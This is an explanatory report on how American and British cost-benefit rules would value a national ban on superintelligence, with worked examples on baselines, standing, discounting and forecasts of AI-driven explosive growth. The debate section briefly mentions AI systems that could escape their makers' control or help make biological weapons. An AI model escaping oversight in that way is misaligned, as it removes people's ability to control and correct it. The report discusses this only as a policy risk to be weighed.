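# Valuing speculative transformative-AI gains in national regulatory cost-benefit analysis

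## How governments weigh a rule, and why a superintelligence ban is a hard case

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for judging a public policy. The analyst adds up what everyone whose interests count would gain and lose from the policy, in money or in units of welfare, and compares the total with what would happen if the government did not act. American and British officials use it on most large regulations and publish the results in a regulatory impact assessment, which sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule or law.

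Suppose an official has to assess a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. The cost is whatever the country gives up by going without it, which on some forecasts is faster growth than any economy has ever had. The benefit is a smaller chance of disaster, up to and including the death of everyone. The official has to estimate both, even though nobody has observed either.

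### What a ban would prohibit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the best-known proposal, the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want an international treaty to stop development everywhere, because they think a superintelligence built in any country would kill people in every country.

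In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the podcast host Liron Shapira asked Tegmark and Ball about the institute's sentence, on which they disagree. Tegmark is an MIT professor and a co-founder of the institute. Ball is a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball first objects that a ban must define what it prohibits, and he expects any workable definition to cover systems that people would want. His example is an AI that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up several sciences and reasons about law better than any lawyer, without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark. He thinks legislators would end up drawing the line at a model generation, for example by allowing GPT-6 and banning GPT-7. Anyone who wanted to learn whether the banned system was safe would then have to build large parts of it, so he expects the state would authorize one group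 to do so, giving that group a monopoly. Ball also doubts that other countries would cooperate.

Tegmark responded that a law need not define superintelligence or even mention it. It could instead require developers to show independent experts that a powerful system will not teach terrorists to make biological weapons or escape its makers' control. He pointed to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. Ball replied that aviation regulators check specific, affirmative things, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than asking for proof that a plane won't crash. He does not see what the equivalent list would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also expects established industries threatened by AI to use a licensing regime to block it.

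This exchange matters to an assessor because the two men describe laws with very different costs. Under Tegmark's licensing law, the costs come from the proof, the delay, and any systems that never pass. Under a ban by model generation, the country loses everything the next model would have done, good or bad. Estimating the costs of a "superintelligence ban" also requires a fixed definition. Here the term means a national legal prohibition on developing AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, for a fixed term or until stated conditions hold, with narrower AI still legal. Ball's mathematician-lawyer-scientist is close to the border of that definition. An assessment has to state whether the ban covers it, because a large part of the forgone gain (the benefit that would have arrived without the ban) depends on the answer.

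### The arithmetic of an ordinary rule

A small example with invented numbers shows the method. A government wants to require landlords to fit a $40 carbon monoxide alarm, which lasts five years, in 800,000 rented homes. The analyst first forecasts what would happen without the rule, which is called the baseline. If landlords would fit alarms in 300,000 of those homes anyway, the rule adds alarms only to the other 500,000, at a cost of $20 million.

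The benefit is the deaths that the alarms prevent, say one a year across those 500,000 homes. To put a dollar value on that, economists use willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to get something. They infer it from surveys or from behavior, such as the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If each household would pay $20 a year to remove a one-in-500,000 risk of a death, together they would pay $10 million a year to prevent one death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not the price of an identifiable person's life.

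Governments discount future benefits, so a benefit counts for less the later it arrives. An amount B that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 3%, five yearly benefits of $10 million have a present value of $45.8 million. Subtracting the $20 million leaves a net benefit of $25.8 million, so the rule looks worth having. An analyst who forgot the baseline and credited the rule with all 800,000 homes would have reported a net benefit of $41.3 million.

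Real assessments follow the same structure. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance*, published in October 2026, assesses a proposal to relax emissions standards at some oil and gas wells. It takes the existing requirements as the baseline, describes the industry using 2023 production data, and models supply and demand to estimate the change in economic surplus, which is what buyers and sellers gain from trading beyond what they pay or spend. The estimate covers 2027 to 2050, in 2024 dollars discounted to 2025. Later chapters cover added emissions, health and employment, and the closing comparison includes a qualitative discussion of the provisions that staff did not quantify. An assessment of a superintelligence ban would need all these chapters, but its industry profile would have to describe an industry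 that does not yet exist.

### The American rules

American agencies have regulated under President Clinton's *Executive Order 12866* since 1993. Before regulating, an agency must identify the problem, including any market failure behind it, and assess the alternatives, including not regulating. It should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires another. It may adopt a rule only on "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". Because benefits must "justify" costs rather than exceed them, and the order expressly counts benefits and costs that are hard to quantify, an agency head has some room for judgment when the figures are incomplete.

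The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small unit inside the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the analysis for "significant" actions. These include any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year and any rule that raises novel legal or policy issues. A superintelligence ban would qualify on both grounds.

An agency would have less trouble than expected naming a market failure, since Ball himself describes one. In Shapira's debate, he defends ordinary liability law, under which a company pays for the harm it causes, but concedes that if a pandemic made with a company's model did $100 trillion of damage, the victims would bankrupt the company and recover very little. Tegmark asks whom the company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball grants that extreme losses are a classic case for public policy beyond liability, but disputes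 how likely they are and whether a broad regulator is the right remedy.

Clinton's order has outlived several changes of administration. The current administration has added new duties, including a cap on total regulatory costs, but the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) still calls Clinton's order the primary governing order on regulatory review. It also reminds agencies that they must weigh benefits as well as costs, even when deregulating. The 1993 text left out independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, but the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) brings them in, so an administration could no longer avoid review by handing the ban to an independent commission.

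A separate manual, OMB's Circular A-4, explains how to do the analysis. The first version dates from September 2003, and the Biden administration replaced it in November 2023 with OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new text set a default discount rate of 2% and recommended both distributional weights (which count a dollar to a poor person for more than a dollar to a rich one) and a global point of view. On January 31, 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. Trump also revoked the 2023 Biden order that had started the revision, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records.

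Nothing OMB issued in 2026 appears to have changed this. In March, OMB director Vought (2026) sent agencies new rates in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, but that is a different circular, and he states that the rates do not apply to regulatory analysis. Scholars have kept arguing for an update. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, the economist Joseph Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supports revision with some caveats.

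For most rules, the choice of circular changes the result modestly, but for a superintelligence ban it changes who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. The 2003 text directs analysts to concentrate on citizens and residents of the United States and to report foreign effects separately. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if a ban averted a global catastrophe, the main total would exclude about 96% of the people it saved. It would also exclude the foreigners who went without cheaper goods and better medicine because of the ban.

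### The British rules

The British counterpart of Circular A-4 is the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on appraisal. The Treasury published a rewritten edition in February 2026 that is 40% shorter than the old one, according to *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance* (Dunton, 2026). The update log for HM Treasury's *The Green Book* lists another revision on October 28, 2026, which changed the approach to discounting after an HM Treasury review of the discount rate (2026).

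Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, departments compare a shortlist of options with "business as usual", the British name for the baseline. Business as usual includes what people, companies and public bodies would do for themselves if the government took no new action. The Treasury warns that overstating the risks of business as usual makes intervention look unduly attractive. For each option, the analyst subtracts discounted costs from discounted benefits to get the net present social value. Social value means value to residents of the United Kingdom, who are under 1% of humanity.

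The analyst also divides benefits by costs to get a benefit-cost ratio, which for the alarm rule would be about 2.3. British ministers and officials had come to rely heavily on such ratios. In the *Green Book Review 2025*, HM Treasury promised to reject arbitrary thresholds, and it did so in the new edition of the Green Book. After ranking options by their ratios, officials must also weigh effects without a price, risk and uncertainty, the cost to public finances, and who gains and who loses. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* quotes with approval the passage saying that a proposal with a ratio below one "may still represent value for money". A British official could therefore recommend a superintelligence ban whose measured costs exceeded its measured benefits, or advise against one whose benefits exceeded its costs, as long as the official gave written reasons.

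Two of the Treasury's other requirements are hard to apply to a ban. The first is that objectives must be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited. A ten-year ban has a time limit, but one that lasts until scientists agree and the public consents does not, and someone would have to decide what counts as agreement. The second is that options that fail the objective are dropped before the detailed comparison, so the wording of the objective affects which alternatives are considered. Tegmark's licensing scheme is ruled out if the aim is that nobody in Britain develops superintelligence before 2037. It stays in, and may turn out cheaper, if the aim is to cut the risk of losing control of an AI system.

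Departments write these assessments themselves, about their own ministers' proposals, which is an obvious weakness. The Treasury leaves the rules on scrutiny and clearance to separate guidance, the Better Regulation Framework. The Regulatory Policy Committee, a panel of independent experts, has traditionally provided the outside check. It publishes opinions on the quality of departments' evidence but cannot veto the policy.

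### Which bans need an assessment

In the United States, whether a superintelligence ban requires a cost-benefit analysis depends on who issues it. The 1993 White House order covers a "rule", which it defines as an agency statement of general applicability and future effect that the agency intends to have the force of law. An act of Congress is not an agency statement, so Congress could ban superintelligence without anyone comparing the social costs and benefits. The Congressional Budget Office would estimate the bill's effect on the federal budget, which is a much narrower question.

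A ban issued as an agency rule would get a full cost-benefit analysis. But an agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, and it is doubtful that any existing statute authorizes one to outlaw a whole line of research. More likely, Congress would pass a ban and agencies would then write rules setting out how much computing power triggers an inspection, which narrower systems are exempt, and what a developer must report. Those rules would need an analysis, but Congress would already have decided whether to have a ban, and agencies can maximize net benefits only where the statute leaves them free to.

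A treaty wouldn't require a cost-benefit analysis either, because the president negotiates it and the Senate consents to it, and neither is an agency writing a rule. The 1993 order also excludes regulations that pertain to a military or foreign affairs function, but it still covers rules on the import or export of non-defense articles. A government that enforced a ban by restricting trade in AI chips might therefore not have to produce an analysis if its lawyers classed the chips as defense articles.

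Calling the ban a national security measure would have a more limited effect. The White House order of 2025 exempts national security and homeland security regulations from its requirements, chiefly that agencies find ten old rules to repeal for each new one. The 1993 order has no general exemption for national security. A civilian agency that issued the ban on security grounds could therefore avoid the ten-for-one requirement but still have to show that the ban's benefits justified its costs.

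Lifting a ban would be quicker than imposing one. In an October 2025 memorandum, OIRA shortened its review of deregulatory actions. Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation* notes that OIRA also cut consultation and encouraged agencies to use legal exemptions from lengthy procedures. If that policy survives, a future administration could repeal an agency-made ban with less scrutiny than its predecessor faced in imposing it.

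Britain is stricter on this point. A department should publish a regulatory impact assessment, which HM Treasury describes as the information that supports the appraisal of new legislation, when the legislation goes before Parliament. A government bill to ban superintelligence would therefore need one. In practice, a treaty would need one too, because it would not bind British companies until Parliament or ministers legislated to carry it out.

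Oddly, American agencies must analyze a rule about oil wells at length, but a statute or treaty, the most plausible ways for the country to ban superintelligence, would require no such analysis. Congress could still commission one. Some people think the existing requirement already reaches too far. In an article excerpted in Speck's (2026) *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that the analysis OIRA demands gives little useful guidance on tax and transfer rules, whose effects economists have measured for decades.

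### Why a ban is a hard case

The alarm rule was easy partly because it was small. Households that would pay $20 a year for safety are about as rich after the rule as before it, so the analyst can treat the $20 as fixed. AI that changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did would be a non-marginal change, meaning one large enough to alter incomes, prices or growth, so values measured for small changes would no longer apply. If incomes rose tenfold, an extra dollar would mean less to people, they would pay more to avoid a given risk of death, and the discount rate would probably change too. The analyst's prices would therefore depend on the outcome they were being used to value. A VSL taken from one-in-500,000 risks has a further problem when the risk is that everybody dies, because no one would survive to pay.

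The Treasury defines "transformational change" as radical, permanent and qualitative, often with tipping points and self-reinforcing effects. Its guidance requires departments that expect such a change to explain their assumptions openly and support them with evidence. The guidance is written for proposals that aim to transform something, whereas a superintelligence ban aims to prevent a transformation that is part of the business-as-usual baseline. Readers tend to skim the baseline in an ordinary assessment, but here it would contain most of the speculation.

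Unlike installing an alarm, which a landlord can undo, a decision about a superintelligence ban risks permanent losses either way. The clearest is extinction, which a ban would be meant to prevent. But repealing a ban would not bring back people who died of a disease that a delayed AI might have cured, and a country that dismantled its leading laboratories might never recover its position. Extinction would be a far larger loss than these, if the risk is real. Ball and Tegmark were arguing about whether it is real and how likely it is.

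Ball and Tegmark did not get far on the evidence, and it is hard to see how they could have. Ball said he had seen no persuasive account of how extinction would come about mechanically. Tegmark answered that, by definition, nobody has seen human extinction, because the two of them would not be there talking if it had happened. Both remarks are fair. The EPA's staff had production figures for existing wells, and a department studying alarms would have coroners' records, but economists have no case to measure in which a country banned a general-purpose technology just before it arrived. An agency still has to try, because the White House standard since 1993 has been the best information an agency can reasonably obtain, even when that information is quite poor.

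The effects of a national ban on superintelligence depend on what other countries do. A carbon monoxide alarm in Ohio works just as well if Ontario has none, but a national ban stops only the laboratories within the country's reach, while the danger its supporters fear crosses borders. If developers abroad carry on at the same pace, the country loses its own industry's share of the gains, though it may still buy some of the products, and it remains exposed to nearly all of the risk. If other governments follow its lead, it forgoes far more growth but gets far more safety. An analyst who estimates either the lost growth or the added safety must therefore forecast what China will do, and neither Circular A-4 nor the Green Book has a standard value for that.

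## What a country would forgo: the baseline and the estimates of AI-driven growth

The main cost of a superintelligence ban is the difference between the economy forecast without the ban and the economy forecast with it. To estimate this cost, the analyst has to predict how AI will affect growth, estimate how much of that growth the ban would stop and for how long, and determine whether the people who lose it have standing.

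### Choosing the baseline

Blomquist (2025), in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, collected comments from the academics who reviewed the 2023 draft circular, including his own. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University wanted agencies to use the status quo as the baseline unless they had evidence for a different path. Kenneth Gillingham of Yale wanted the baseline to be "as realistic as possible". The two approaches produce similar baselines for most rules, but not for a ban on superintelligence. American growth has held at about 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). An analyst who extends that trend as the baseline assumes that superintelligence never arrives, so a ban would prevent nothing and have almost no cost.

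The analyst has to make the same assumption about the arrival of transformative AI when estimating the ban's costs and its benefits. An assessment that counted forgone explosive growth as a cost of the ban, but measured the danger as if AI stayed as it is, would be using two different baselines.

Christina Romer of Berkeley, another reviewer, doubted that agencies could afford a realistic baseline. Forecasting technology and growth takes so much research that she wondered "whether the improved analytical baseline would itself pass a cost–benefit test". It might not for a rule on carbon monoxide alarms, but it surely would for a superintelligence ban, because nearly everything at stake there depends on the baseline.

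An agency can also legally exclude forgone growth from its assessment through its choice of baseline. The 2023 circular let agencies measure a rule against a baseline with or without the rule's authorizing statute, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a research group at George Washington University. If Congress passed a ban and an agency then wrote the detailed rules, a with-statute baseline would already include the ban. The assessment would therefore leave out the forgone growth and cover little more than inspections and paperwork.

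### A delayed gain and a lost one

Suppose every country adopts the same ten-year ban, so that superintelligence arrives everywhere ten years late. In an invented example, a country's output starts at 100 and grows 2% a year. Superintelligence would raise growth to 6% for 20 years before it returns to 2%.

| Year | No ban | Ten-year ban | Ban never lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 179 | 122 | 122 |
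| 20 | 321 | 218 | 149 |
| 30 | 391 | 391 | 181 |
| 40 | 477 | 477 | 221 |

By year 30 the country with the ten-year ban has caught up completely, because it has had the same 20 fast years and ten slow ones in a different order. Its loss is the output it missed along the way, about 16 years' worth of today's output before discounting. If the government never lifts the ban, the loss by year 30 is about 33 years' worth, and each later year adds more than two years' worth. An analyst who treats a delay as a permanent loss therefore doubles the estimated loss over 30 years and exaggerates it further after that.

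The country catches up only because the fast growth ends. If superintelligence raised growth to 6% forever, a ten-year delay would leave the country about 32% poorer in every later year than it would have been without the delay. The analyst therefore has to say whether AI brings one large rise in living standards or permanently faster growth, and nobody has evidence about growth that far ahead. Anyone who dies before the gains arrive also loses from a delay. If the analyst gives standing only to people alive now, more of the gain counts as lost.

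Instead of delaying superintelligence, a national ban might just change where companies build it. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) write down what residents would then earn. Leaving out taxes and benefits, it is

residents' income = wages + (1 − ζ_K) × capital income + (1 − ζ_AI) × AI income,

where ζ_K and ζ_AI are the shares of capital and AI that foreigners own. Say that payments for AI come to 10% of national output. If residents own three quarters of the AI and a ban pushes all of it abroad, they lose income worth 7.5% of output every year, even though their offices go on using the same systems. If foreigners already own nine tenths, residents lose only 1%. The United States is closer to the first position and Britain to the second, so the same ban would cost an American company town more than a British one.

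Growiec and his co-authors leave out a country's earnings from selling AI abroad, which an American analyst would have to add to the loss. They also suspect that AI companies are keeping prices low for now to grow quickly. A country without its own AI industry would have less protection if prices later rose. All this assumes that residents could still buy foreign AI. If the law also prohibited using superintelligence, they would lose the productivity gains too.

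The ban defined here leaves narrower AI legal, which shrinks the forgone gain. Growiec and colleagues distinguish AI that people use as a tool, AI that fully automates some essential tasks, and AI that automates all of them. A superintelligence ban would stop the country somewhere before full automation, so only the gains beyond that point count as a cost. If all AI would have raised incomes by 60% over 20 years and narrower AI alone would raise them by 35%, the country forgoes 25 percentage points. It may forgo less, because some of the money and staff that would have gone into superintelligence would go into narrower systems. It may also forgo more, because companies might avoid lawful work near the legal limit for fear of prosecution.

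Superintelligence might also not have arrived soon even without a ban. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list forecasts of when machines will outperform people at all economically valuable work. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted 2027, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2030, two models based on computing power gave 2033 and 2040, and a survey of AI researchers gave 2047. A ban from 2027 to 2037 would cover three of these five dates. The forecasts date from early 2025 or before, so a department would need newer ones.

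Even with an assumed arrival date, the length of the delay depends on what the ban stops. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in year 15. If a ten-year ban stops only the final step, and lawful work on narrower AI continues to lay the foundations, the ban causes no delay. If it also stops work on the foundations, it could delay arrival to year 25. For an arrival in year 3, the same two assumptions give delays of seven and ten years.

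### Whose gains and losses count

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the main total includes only effects on Americans. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, under the revoked 2023 version agencies were to consider effects on American strategic interests, on Americans living abroad and, in some cases, on foreigners abroad. An agency that counted effects worldwide also had to report those on Americans separately, unless it could not do so with reasonable accuracy.

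Moving from domestic to global standing increases the number of lives at stake more than the forgone output. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and produces about a quarter of its output. If a worldwide ban held back every economy in proportion, the move would multiply the forgone output by about four and the number of lives at stake by about 25. If the analyst values every life equally, the ratio of the ban's benefits to its costs would rise about sixfold.

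William Pizer, another reviewer whom Blomquist quotes, wanted agencies to value effects abroad by what the people there would pay. People in poorer countries can pay less to avoid a risk of death, so that method would lower the value assigned to foreign lives and remove much of the ban's advantage.

Most of the reviewers wanted the main analysis to stay domestic. Viscusi wrote that American policy should reflect the preferences of American citizens and is not meant to promote worldwide welfare. Joseph Cordes would treat the full global figure as an upper bound and reduce it to what Americans would pay to help people elsewhere. Gillingham, the strongest defender of global figures, objected that a simple domestic calculation ignores reciprocity, meaning that other governments may respond to what the United States does. Reciprocity is a good reason to forecast foreign reactions carefully, but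 it does not settle who should have standing, because an analyst can include those reactions and still count only the results for Americans.

Standing matters just as much if a ban only moves the industry abroad. Under the 2003 circular, profits that go to investors in Shanghai instead of Californians count as lost. From a global point of view, they are mostly a transfer, so almost all of the cost disappears.

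### How growth could explode

Economists often describe an economy with an equation such as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α).

Output, Y, depends on capital, K (machines and buildings), labor, L, and how productively people combine them, A. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so if a country adds machines but not workers, each new machine adds less output than the last, because there are fewer workers per machine. Saving more therefore makes a country richer but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

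AI that could do every job would remove that limit. A company that needed workers could buy machines to run its other machines, so labor would grow in step with capital. With suitable units, the equation shrinks to Y = A × K, and the growth rate of capital, and of output while A is steady, becomes

g = sA − δ,

where s is the share of output that the country invests and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an investment rate of 20%, a depreciation rate of 5% and capital worth 2.5 years of output, which makes A equal to 0.4. Those figures give growth of 3%. If A doubled, growth would be 11%, and if it doubled again, 27%. In an economy that needs human workers, doubling A raises incomes but does not permanently raise growth.

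AI could also speed up the growth of A itself. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. A shortage of chips for experiments or of training data could slow this loop. New ideas also tend to get harder to find as a field matures.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a technological loop, in which progress in one field speeds up research in others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation where AI takes over all software research but only 5% of tasks in other sectors, output approaches infinity within six years.

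Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that infinite output is impossible. They expect growth in a fully automated economy to approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, which has historically been 20–30% a year. Their estimate leaves out energy shortages, which would slow growth, and breakthroughs such as fusion power, which would speed it up.

People often use "loop" for different claims. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates an ordinary feedback loop, which most technologies have, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without extra people or chips from outside. An intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time, is a much stronger claim. Evidence that AI helps AI researchers shows only that the ordinary loop exists.

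### How slow tasks hold back the rest

The main argument against explosive growth is that an economy needs many kinds of work at once, and some will stay slow. A small invented economy shows the effect. It has two kinds of work, cognitive (C) and hands-on (H), which receive a third and two thirds of its income. Both start at 1, and output follows

1/Y = (1/3)/C + (2/3)/H.

Output therefore also starts at 1. If AI makes cognitive work ten times as productive, output rises to 1.43. At a thousand times, it reaches 1.4993, and it never passes 1.5 even with infinite cognitive work. Doubling the hands-on work without any AI would also raise output by 50%.

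How tightly the slow work binds depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. The example uses σ = 0.5. In general, if AI makes infinitely productive a set of tasks that receives a share s of income, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. At that value, automating a third of the economy raises output by less than a fifth. At σ = 0.75 the same automation more than triples output, and at σ = 1 the formula puts no upper limit on output. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at σ = 0.5 infinitely good software would raise output by about 2%.

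This calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so it understates the gain. If AI did all the office work, some office workers would learn to wire houses or look after patients. In the two-task economy, if these workers doubled the amount of hands-on work done, output would reach 3 instead of 1.5. The calculation also covers only a single moment, but over time AI would take on more of the slow tasks, and it might help design the robots to do them.

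Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate the whole path, letting automation speed up both production and research. In the slow simulation, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate they have in American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The dates in the fast simulation are hard to take literally because it starts with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the American average.

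They run the slow version under three assumptions: machines eventually take over every task, machines approach full automation without reaching it, or 3% of tasks always need a person. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so a superintelligence ban that only kept a few last tasks in human hands would barely reduce growth this century. In the fast version, automating those last tasks makes the difference between explosive growth and a slowdown within decades. A real ban would probably also slow the automation of other tasks, so it would still reduce growth to some extent in the slow version.

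The slow version is also less secure than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of all the feedback in one number, Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The slow version has a Φ of 0.95 and the fast version 2.06. Below 1, when machines approach full automation without reaching it, growth eventually settles at

g = Φn / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. A Φ of 0.95 gives eventual growth of 19% a year, though only in the distant future, while 0.90 gives 9%. No economist can measure the feedback in an economy that finely.

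### The range of estimates

The lowest well-known estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. For example, if AI affected 5% of costs and cut those costs by 15%, productivity would rise by a one-time 0.75%. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, the two estimates imply output gains of about 1% and 7%.

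Both estimates concern the AI that companies were expected to adopt within a decade, most of which would stay legal under a superintelligence ban. Even if Acemoglu's figure is accurate, it doesn't measure the cost of the ban, because the country would keep most of those gains.

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had earlier set out both sides of the argument in a single 2019 model. In that model, bottlenecks can hold growth down even as AI advances, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek review the models of nearly complete automation. They expect automating production alone to have dramatic effects, because machines could then build more machines.

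In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the objections to explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They judged explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but did not think high confidence was justified. The research group Epoch AI used similar reasoning to build a model called GATE, which users can run with their own assumptions. It links spending on computing power to the tasks that AI can do, and feeds the extra output back into investment. GATE helps show which assumptions matter, but its results are only as reliable as the assumptions a user enters.

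Charles Jones takes a middle position. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects weak links to delay the large gains. He observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post on his essay, also argues that the debate pays too little attention to health, where AI might speed up research on diseases such as cancer. Output figures capture little of the value of a longer life, so an assessment based on them alone would miss part of the forgone gain.

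Some readers find even Jones's fast scenario too slow. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives that scenario's growth rate in 2040 as 13% but predicts at least 30%, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. The March version of Jones's paper gave a rate of just under 10% and warned on its first page that the numbers might change. A department that cited the paper would have to say which version it used.

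*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists take much more seriously than AI researchers do. Davidson and colleagues also include bottlenecks, but find that growth still explodes if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. So the forecasts also differ over how soon AI will reach the slow tasks, and past automation is no guide to that timing if AI is a break with the past.

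### Recent evidence on both sides

The best recent evidence for the research loop comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. After seeing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the AI company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

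The finding matters to an assessment mainly because it affects when superintelligence is expected to arrive. If superintelligence was eight years away at the old pace, it is four years away at double the pace, so a ten-year ban would forgo more of the gain but also cover more of the dangerous period. But AI should improve fastest on well-specified tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. METR's result is mostly evidence about productivity. If AI did 80% of the work on a project instantly and people did the remaining 20% sequentially at the old speed, the project would go only five times as fast.

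In an August 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen. Growiec and colleagues call AI's economic effects disappointing so far, except in a few uses such as coding. They suggest that companies adopt new technology slowly and that their productivity often dips while they reorganize around it.

Profit is an imperfect guide to growth. If every company in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Still, a flat share would be unlikely if a boom were already under way. METR's and McKinsey's findings are compatible, because AI research can speed up for years before the rest of the economy does, as the weak-links argument predicts. An analyst could reasonably use METR's evidence to assume an earlier arrival date and McKinsey's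 to assume slower growth afterward.

### From scenarios to one number

An analyst facing such a range would normally give each scenario a probability and take the weighted average. The next table does this for a 20-year ban that holds growth at 2%. The growth rates loosely follow the published range, but the probabilities are invented. Today's output is set to 1.

| Growth without the ban | Probability | Output after 20 years | Gain over the 2% path | Probability × gain |
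|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 55% | 1.55 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 4% | 30% | 2.19 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 10% | 6.73 | 5.24 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 5% | 190 | 188.6 | 9.43 |

The expected forgone gain in year 20 is the sum of the last column, about 10.2 times today's output. The fastest scenario accounts for 92% of that gain, although the analyst gives it only a 1-in-20 chance. In the most likely scenario, a country with the ban forgoes 6% of today's output.

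The expected gain is therefore most sensitive to the fastest scenario. Cutting that scenario's probability from 5% to 1%, and giving the difference to the slowest scenario, reduces the expected gain from 10.2 to 2.7. Keeping the probability at 5% but lowering the growth rate from 30% to 25% reduces the gain to about 5.0. Economists have mostly measured the slower scenarios, which hardly affect the average. Raising growth in the slowest scenario from 2.2% to 2.7%, a change nearly as large as the gap between Acemoglu and his critics, adds less than 0.1.

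To get the expected output, the analyst also has to calculate output on each growth path separately and then average the results. Averaging the growth rates first would give 4.9% a year, which multiplies output by only 2.6 over 20 years and puts the forgone gain at 1.1. That figure is too low by a factor of nine, because compounding makes one very fast path worth far more than several moderately fast ones.

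Models in which output becomes infinite cause a worse problem, because any nonzero probability of infinite output within the period makes the expected gain infinite, and no finite benefit could then justify the ban. Since real output cannot be infinite, the analyst has to cap it, perhaps by the energy or land available. The result then depends largely on the cap, and growth economics offers little help in choosing it.

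AI becomes powerful soonest in the fastest scenario, so that scenario may also be the most dangerous. Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because someone who breaks a single link, such as the financial system, can do enormous harm. An analyst who takes the full gain from the 30% row and assesses the danger separately would count growth that a catastrophe might prevent. The analyst should instead give each row its own probability of catastrophe and count the gain only in outcomes where people survive to receive it.

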